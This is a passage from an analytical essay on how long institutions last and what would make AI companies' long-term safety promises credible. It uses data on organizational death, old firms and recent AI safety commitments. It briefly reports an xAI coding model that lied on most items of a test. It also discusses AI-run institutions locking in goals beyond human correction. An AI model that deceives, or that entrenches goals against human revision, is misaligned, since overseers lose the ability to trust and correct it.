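International organizations resemble custodians more than most companies do, because governments usually set them up with no end date and nobody can buy them. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a count in which 218 of the 561 international organizations created since 1815 (39%) no longer existed.

Their own study uses a sample of 150 organizations and separates death from replacement by a new organization and absorption by an existing one. An organization counts as dead if it has fewer than three member states, has not held a full meeting for ten years or has lost its secretariat, and no other body has taken over its work. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had been absorbed. So 41% had ended, but only 24% had left nobody doing their work. Neither figure estimates the chance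 of ending within a century, because many of the survivors are still young.

An organization can also pass this test while doing very little. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined how active international economic organizations had been since 1950. About 52% were working, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies" that merely endured. A beneficiary would be no better off with a zombie than with a dead custodian, so a count of surviving organizations may greatly overstate how many promises are still being kept.

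Debre and Dijkstra also tested what helps an organization last. Clauses that let members amend or leave the treaty made no difference, although negotiators add them to help organizations cope with shocks. Organizations with more than 50 staff were more likely to survive. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff can fight to keep the organization going.

That explanation is plausible, but the staff figures are uncertain. Exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the gaps were among those that had ended. The researchers classed an organization as small if the records described it but gave no sign of a large staff. Dead organizations with sparse records were therefore more likely to count as small, which would make size look more protective than it was. Governments may also give more staff to organizations they already intend to keep. *The Death of Major International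 Organizations* also finds that major organizations end much less often than minor ones, but it counts 21 major ones that have died since 1815.

### Very old firms and universities

In 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 companies more than 200 years old. According to the Taipei Times (2015), 3,146 of them were in Japan, 837 in Germany, 222 in the Netherlands and 196 in France. Daepp and colleagues acknowledge that such firms conflict with their results. At the death rate they estimated, about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach 100 years and none would reach 200. The rate for listed North American companies evidently does not apply to family inns and breweries.

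The number of old firms is uncertain. The research firm Teikoku Databank counted 1,813 Japanese companies over 200 years old, according to Asia Business Daily, while Funabashi's *Businesses Made in Nippon* gives about 1,200. The counts use different databases and perhaps different ideas of when a firm began.

It can be just as hard to say when a firm ended. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder founded in 578, is often called the oldest company in the world. It went into liquidation in 2006, and another company bought its assets. In a 2011 essay on cryonics, Mike Darwin noted that many of the oldest firms had been through takeovers and complete changes of business, often more than once. The survival of a firm's name is therefore weak evidence that anyone has kept the promises it made long ago.

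*Building Biostasis Organizations to Last* claims that universities make up 70 of the 85 institutions over 500 years old. But Teikoku Databank counts 47 Japanese companies of that age, which would bring the total to at least 117. The essay also says that only 39 universities still operating date from before 1500, so the other 31 would all have to come from the next 25 years. Universities clearly can last a long time, but the ratio must depend on a narrow definition of an institution.

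Darwin's essay also shows how easily such counts can be mistaken for odds of survival. A Japanese research firm had found that 21,666 of the 1,975,620 companies in its database were more than a century old. Darwin divided the first number by the second and concluded that a business has a 1.096% chance of lasting a century. But this is the share of existing companies that are over a century old, and the chance of lasting that long depends on how many companies had been founded in Japan by 1909. If there had been 100,000, about 22% of them survived, and if there had been 2 million, about 1% did.

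He made a better comparison with American nonprofits, using their failure rates to estimate an 8% chance that an organization would keep a patient frozen for a century. Even this estimate is hard to reconcile with his data, in which about 95% of nonprofits had failed within 30 years. A new organization would therefore have at most about a 5% chance, though one that has already lasted 30 years should do better.

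### Studying only the famous cases

*Building Biostasis Organizations to Last* takes its criticism of management books mainly from Phil Rosenzweig, who wrote *The Halo Effect* (2007). One of the errors he lists is "connecting the winning dots", which means looking for features that successful firms share without checking whether failed firms had them too.

A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 custodians start out and 100 last a century. Of those 100, 80 have boards that choose their own successors, which looks like a strong pattern. But if 720 of the 900 failures had such boards too, the boards made no difference:

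| Board | Started | Lasted a century | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own successors | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Any other kind | 200 | 20 | 10% |

Several features of the surviving institutions in the first table also appear in the failed ones. Alcor's directors believe in cryonics, but so did Beverly Greenberg of the failed New York society. Alcor keeps its patients' money in a trust, and Michigan's cemeteries had trusts too. These features may still help an institution last, but finding them in a survivor doesn't prove that they do.

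Rosenzweig also warns against reversing cause and effect. Profitable companies often have social responsibility programs, but perhaps only because they can afford them. Alcor has its $18 million partly because it has lasted long enough to collect it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman adds that success is partly luck, so the best companies of one period tend to do worse in the next whether or not they change anything. Several firms praised in the bestseller *Built to Last* declined soon after it came out.

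Famous failures mislead in the other direction, by making failure look more common than it is. Chatsworth is well documented because of a lawsuit and newspaper reports, while the New York society's loss of its patients drew less attention. Smart stole about 31% of Michigan's cemetery trust money, and few people have had reason to write about the owners who did not steal the other 69%.

The most useful evidence comes from counts that included cases whether or not they failed, such as California's survey of its licensed cemeteries and the list of all documented freezings through 1973. Each covers one kind of custodian in one period, so neither is a basis for estimating how likely a seed bank or an AI company is to fail.

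### The short record of AI commitments

AI companies first made formal safety commitments to governments in 2023, so nobody can yet measure how long such promises last. Most studies have instead scored what the companies publish.

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. They then looked for evidence that each company had passed in what it had published before the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13%.

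The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. With 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average cannot exceed 21%, so 17% is probably right.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but does not disclose how, perhaps for good security reasons, scores zero. Companies that make no images or audio received full marks for labeling such content. OpenAI's high score does not reflect its pledge of computing power for superalignment, which was not one of the eight commitments.

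At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked 16 signatories the following February and found that most had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published no framework.

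The other 12 companies had frameworks, but these were often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared them with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would score 54%, so a lack of better ideas in a young industry does not fully explain the low scores. The frameworks' wording also made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments.

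Breaches were easier to find where a rule was specific. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several from 2025 and 2026. xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI released a model without the extra safeguards its own framework seemed to require, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which looks for violations, so her examples show that companies break or reinterpret their rules, but not how often.

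She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that the promise to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a company that tests its own models and must pause if it finds a danger has a reason not to find one.

In the broadest recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

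Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to customers. These are good reasons to treat the letter grades with caution, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

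All four of those companies had also signed the Seoul promise, about two years before the index. If each of the 20 signatories independently had a 1% chance per year of weakening its pledge, the chance of four or more doing so within two years would be about 0.06%. Either the annual risk was well above 1% or the retreats were connected. According to the index, some of the companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, so one company's retreat gives the others a reason to follow.

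## What would make a century-scale AI safety promise believable

Anthropic's stored models are most like the seeds in Svalbard. Both cost little to keep and can sit untouched for years, and a visitor to either building can't tell whether the contents are still good. But a gene bank has to regrow its samples, and each harvest can lose a gene, whereas a computer can copy weights exactly and check the result. A stolen model might also do harm, unlike a stolen packet of barley.

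A safety body that is promised control of an AI company resembles the boards that looked after Franklin's money and Alcor's patients, where a lot depended on who chose the next members. It also resembles the Coast Guard watching over the port of Valdez, because it may need to act only once in decades and has to be alert when it does. Unlike Franklin's managers, who were in charge of money, a safety body is in charge of a company whose staff can resist its decisions by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

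Expensive safety work is like mowing graves or pumping out West Valley's trenches because the operator pays for it every year and can save money by doing less. But a developer that pauses might lose its customers to a competitor within months, a risk that a cemetery doesn't run by continuing to mow. The sums are also far larger. If Anthropic's computing commitments cost about $45 billion a year, an endowment earning 3% above inflation would need $1.5 trillion to cover them indefinitely. A reserve for a one-year pause would need at most $45 billion, a little over half of what Anthropic raised by selling shares. Such a reserve is conceivable, but the company's pause commitment never came with one.

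### A trustee the operator cannot replace

Alcor's trust and Boston's insurance company kept money away from the people who might have spent it, but the bank in Michigan did not. A trustee therefore protects a fund only if the operator cannot dismiss the trustee or move the account.

Even a secure fund can be too small, as most of California's cemetery funds were, and a government can seize it, as the Crown did with the chantries. Neither problem is serious for stored models, because an endowment of about $7 million might be enough to keep a hundred of them.

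A trustee could also have helped OpenAI keep its pledge of computing power. If OpenAI had given a trustee prepaid computing contracts in July 2023, the superalignment team would not have had to ask managers for each allocation. But a trustee could not have made OpenAI give the team access to its newest models, and money held in trust cannot stop a company from releasing an unsafe one.

### An outsider who can sue

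The attorneys general of California and Delaware got real concessions from OpenAI in 2025 because they could have gone to court. In Missouri, the official with that power asked the court to dismiss the complaint about the Axtell trust. Giving more than one outsider the right to go to court would be safer.

Anthropic could probably have given an outsider the right to enforce its trust. Delaware's law on purpose trusts allows a trust agreement to specify who may enforce the trust, and Morley and colleagues mention only the company and certain stockholders as enforcers. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, but its narrow powers exist mainly to keep the trust under Delaware law. An outsider would need information as well as the right to sue, and loops notes that the trust does not have to file anything publicly.

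Lawsuits are also slow. The Chatsworth families won their case years after the bodies had thawed, and Musk lost his because he had waited too long to sue. A right to sue could protect how a company is governed, which changes over years, but it would do little about a dangerous model that goes from training to release in a few months, unless a judge were willing to stop the release before hearing the arguments.

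### Copies in different countries

A second site saved ICARDA's collection, but a custodian of AI models has to weigh the benefit of each extra copy against the risk of theft. Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing its copy each year and a 0.1% chance of having it stolen, all these risks are independent, and the custodian replaces lost copies within the year.

| Number of copies | Chance that the model survives 100 years | Chance of no theft in 100 years |
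|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 74% |

Under these assumptions, it is worth keeping a second copy but not a third, unless the model is so weak that its theft would not matter.

Encryption eases the trade-off between protecting the weights from theft and protecting them from loss. A custodian can encrypt the weights, split the key into three parts so that any two unlock the file, and leave each part with an institution in a different country. A thief who robbed one institution could not read the weights, and if one part were lost, the other two would still work. The agreement would also have to specify who may combine the parts after the company is gone, a gap that ICARDA's arrangement with Svalbard left open.

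Copying does not help with the other two kinds of promise. For example, safety boards in two countries would not back each other up, because they might give the company opposite orders.

### A successor paid in advance

United States law specifies who takes over closed uranium mills. West Valley also had a known successor, but the fund that successor was due to receive was far too small.

Nectome, an Oregon company that plans to preserve people after death, wants to make storing them attractive to another company that might take over the work. For each person, it intends to put 100 times the current yearly cost of storage into a separate nonprofit modeled on Alcor's trust. If that money earned 3% a year above inflation, the income would be three times the cost of storage. The new company could then keep up to two-thirds of the income as profit without shrinking the fund. At a 1% return, the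 income would only cover storage. The fund does not exist yet because Nectome has not preserved anyone.

A fund that attracts good successors will also attract bad ones. Clayton Smart, for example, wanted Michigan's cemeteries for their trust money. A trustee should therefore hold the principal and pay the successor a fee each year, after the work is done.

For stored models, the successor could be a national library or a university. It would need the weights, the means to decrypt them and the software to run them, and the handover would have to be ready before a bankruptcy began. A promise to pause is much harder to transfer, because a library has no power to make a company pause. At most, Anthropic could attach conditions to the models, so that a buyer would take on the safety duties along with the weights. A bankruptcy court might still set those conditions aside to get creditors a better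 price.

### Storage that needs no upkeep

American rules let designers of a nuclear waste site count on guards for only 100 years, after which the site must be safe without them. Nectome has a comparable fallback for the people it preserves. It fixes tissue with chemicals, so instead of using liquid nitrogen it can store the body at about −32°C, which an ordinary industrial freezer can maintain. If the company and its fund both failed, its last act would be to move the bodies to permafrost, where it expects them to stay cold enough for centuries with no one looking after them.

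Finding such a place is difficult. Nectome has asked for ideas on keeping bodies between −25°C and −35°C for 99% of a century. According to the University of Oslo's *The Earth's coldest permafrost is in a mountain in Antarctica*, the coldest ground in researchers' models of the Northern Hemisphere is −22°C, in northeast Greenland. The coldest on Earth is −36°C, on an Antarctic mountain. The models are accurate to about 2°C, so the Arctic almost certainly has no ground in Nectome's range. Warmer ground might still be good enough because the chemicals do much of the preserving, but nobody has observed a treated body for a hundred years.

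The Svalbard vault has a milder version of the same problem. Machinery cools its storage rooms to −18°C, while the mountain around them is at −3°C to −4°C, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *The Facility*. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* says that permafrost and thick rock would keep the seeds frozen even without power. In a long power cut, though, the seeds would age faster.

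Two Europeans who died in 1991 and 1992 have already had permafrost burials in Yellowknife, in northern Canada, according to Cabin Radio, a local news outlet. The funeral director packed each sealed metal casket in dry ice and had workers dig until they reached frozen ground, which she remembers as 12 and 14 feet down. A cryonicist who visited in the 1990s said the graves were only six feet deep, too shallow to reach permafrost. Pipes lead down to the caskets for lowering a thermometer, but the funeral director does not know of anyone who has taken a reading since.

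When Cabin Radio's reporters visited the Yellowknife graves in May 2023, about thirty years after the burials, they found no headstones and could not firmly establish who was buried there. The region's air had been warming by 0.6°C a decade since 1970, and the permafrost was thawing. The president of the Cryonics Society of Canada was trying to trace the families, hoping to move the bodies to a staffed facility. Tom Zubko, who was a councillor in Inuvik when the town considered a cemetery for such burials, thought they needed "a certain amount of guardianship", which the Yellowknife graves did not have.

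Nectome's plan also depends on somebody moving the bodies to permafrost after the money has run out. They would need good records, since about half the people the company has talked to would rather be cremated than left with no custodian. Deep rock is a better safeguard than permafrost in this respect, because the waste is already inside it when the custodian fails.

AI companies can apply the same idea by requiring a safety committee to sign off on every release. Nothing then goes out while its members are absent, whereas a committee that has to step in to stop a release lets everything through when it is inattentive. Anthropic's board had the weaker kind of default in 2026, when the trust left a seat empty and the chief executive could usually break a tie. A stronger rule might bar the board from certain decisions until the trust had filled the seat. Such rules create pressure to change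 them or to appoint people who sign whatever they receive, so they work best when the company cannot amend them alone.

### When an organization should have an end date

These safeguards are all meant to make a custodian last. Jaag (2026), in *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, asks when lasting is a good idea. The paper compares three rules for a charitable foundation: it must continue for as long as it can afford to, close on a fixed date, or leave the choice to later boards. Jaag works for an economics consultancy and a foundation. The argument is based on a mathematical model and uses no data.

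Leaving open the choice of whether to close an institution is never worse than fixing it in advance if one well-informed person who shares the founder's aims makes every decision. That person can close the institution whenever continuing isn't worthwhile.

Perpetuity can be better when the foundation depends on early work that no contract can specify, such as building up a team's expertise. In the model, a manager who puts in effort *e* bears a cost of *ce*²/2. The effort produces a benefit of *ηe* while the foundation is open and nothing if it closes. The manager personally gets a share *α* of the benefit. Times turn out to be good with probability *p*, and in bad times a sensible board would close. The manager's best choice is then:

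effort if the board may close = *pαη*/*c*

effort if the foundation is perpetual = *αη*/*c*

The manager works harder for a perpetual foundation because closure can no longer take away the reward, but the foundation has to stay open in bad times. For example, suppose *p* is 80%, *α* is one half, *η*²/*c* is $100 million, and staying open in bad times costs $60 million before counting the benefit of the manager's work.

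| Expected value, in millions of dollars | Perpetual | Board may close |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the manager's work | 50 | 32 |
| Cost of that work | −12.5 | −8 |
| Loss from staying open in bad times | −12 | 0 |
| Total | 25.5 | 24 |

Both totals leave out the direct value of operating in good times, which is the same under either rule. Perpetuity is worth $1.5 million more here, even though a board facing bad times would be right to want to close. The advantage is fragile, because letting the board close would be better if the loss in bad times were above $67.5 million. If the loss were below $40 million, the board would stay open anyway and the rule would make no difference.

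A fixed end date deals with the opposite problem, that later directors may keep the foundation going after it has stopped being useful because they enjoy the prestige, control or salaries. It stops them from doing so and assures early staff that their work will count until then. The best date is when another year would no longer be worth its cost, even counting the extra effort that a longer life would encourage from early staff.

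An AI oversight body could suffer from both problems. Its inspectors would need years to learn how a developer's systems work, and would have less reason to do so if the body might close soon. It could also become one of the "zombies" that Gray found among international economic organizations. But Jaag's model omits a threat that is probably bigger, a company that wants to get rid of its overseer. The later boards in the model either share the founder's aims or are too keen to survive. With a fixed end date, a hostile company could wait for the body to close. Leaving the decision to close it open would be even worse if the company's owners made that decision.

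Jaag also suggests a mixed design, in which a permanent organization has time-limited mandates for activities whose prospects are uncertain. An oversight body could permanently hold the power to appoint directors, while its detailed rules on training or releasing models come up for renewal every three years. If nobody renews a rule, the old version should stay in force; otherwise the company could weaken the rule by stalling its renewal.

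An international halt on AI development would be a harder case. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) favor a halt on frontier systems until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume, which they think could take decades. Nobody could set the end date in advance, and the staff of the body overseeing the halt would be poor judges of when to stop, since success would end their jobs. The body would also have to survive that long. Its chance of lasting thirty years would be 74% with a 1% annual risk of failure and 55% with a 2% risk.

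### If the next ten years decide everything

A century may be the wrong test for AI promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They reason that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, research should speed up enormously. Governments and companies would then face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

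If they are right, a safety body that works until 2036 and then collapses may have done its job, and money set aside for 2126 would be better spent now. It is also much easier to keep a safety body working for ten years than for a hundred.

The best reply comes from the same paper. Custodians mostly fail because of events such as a sale, a war or a new competitor, and an accelerated decade would contain far more of them. If a custodian had a 1% annual risk of failure, all of it from such events, and events came ten times as fast, its chance of lasting the decade would fall from 90% to about 37%, the same as for an ordinary century. If only half the risk sped up, the chance would be about 57%. Human decisions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual pace,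 the 21 days' notice that OpenAI's foundation must give California would cover about seven months of ordinary change.

The objection still changes which safeguards matter most. For a promise to pause, endowments and successors become less urgent, while fast inspection and approval rules become more urgent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the acceleration begins. A long test is still appropriate for stored models and a decades-long halt.

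### Too much persistence

Every custodian so far has depended on people who die, forget, quarrel or change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. A computer can store a detailed statement of an institution's goals and correct copying errors, so the text need never change. AI systems that understood and shared those goals could run the institution, and if one system's goals began to drift, its owners or the other systems could restore it from an earlier copy. Copies stored far apart could survive any local disaster. If the institution could also fend off rivals, the paper argues, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

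That would reverse the lesson of the older cases. With such technology, priests might still be singing masses in chantries founded in the sixteenth century, and nobody could have turned Franklin's apprentice loans into anything else. Mistakes would also be harder to correct than a broken promise. A company that drops a safety rule can adopt it again, but people living under a permanent institution might have no way to change it. Barnett and Scher favor a halt but rate it a medium risk for locking in bad values or conditions.

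The argument makes two demanding assumptions, that developers can make AI systems reliably hold the goals they are given and that the institution faces no opponent strong enough to overturn it. Neither OpenAI's foundation, with its overlapping board, nor Anthropic's trust, with its long-empty board seat, comes close to meeting these conditions. For both bodies, failing too early is the more likely problem.

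Anyone designing a safety body should decide now what AI may keep fixed, before AI takes over more of the institution's work. AI systems could safely preserve records and warn people when a company is drifting from its promises, but they should not have the power to stop people from changing those promises. This limit leaves the institution open to human weakness, but without it, AI could make the promises permanent.

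### Promises nobody can revise

A promise can also be a mistake from the start, or become one, as in Häggström's example of a stored model that proves too dangerous to keep. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it cited competitors as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Jaag's result about open choice supports the objection in general terms, because a well-informed decision-maker who shares the founder's aims gains nothing by giving up the power to change course.

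The weak point is the assumption about the decision-maker. A company that has to choose between its promise and tens of billions of dollars does not meet that assumption, even if everyone involved is honest. So the best reply is to have someone outside the company decide whether the promise can change, as a court did for Franklin's money. The court refused a change in 1960, which left the fund free to lend to medical students but kept the Boston school waiting for more than thirty years.

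An AI company could not wait that long, but it could accept a shorter version. It could tighten a safety rule immediately, but to loosen one it would need an outside body's consent and would have to publish its reasons and then wait perhaps 90 days. Emergency changes could take effect immediately but would expire unless the outside body confirmed them. Anthropic's trust already protects its own terms in a similar way, by requiring a rising supermajority of stockholders to override the trustees. The lawyers who helped draft those terms called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", which is a fair reason to leave room for changes.

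If Anthropic had needed the trustees' consent to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, they might well have given it, because the argument about competitors is serious. But outsiders would then have known whether anyone without a financial stake found that argument convincing.
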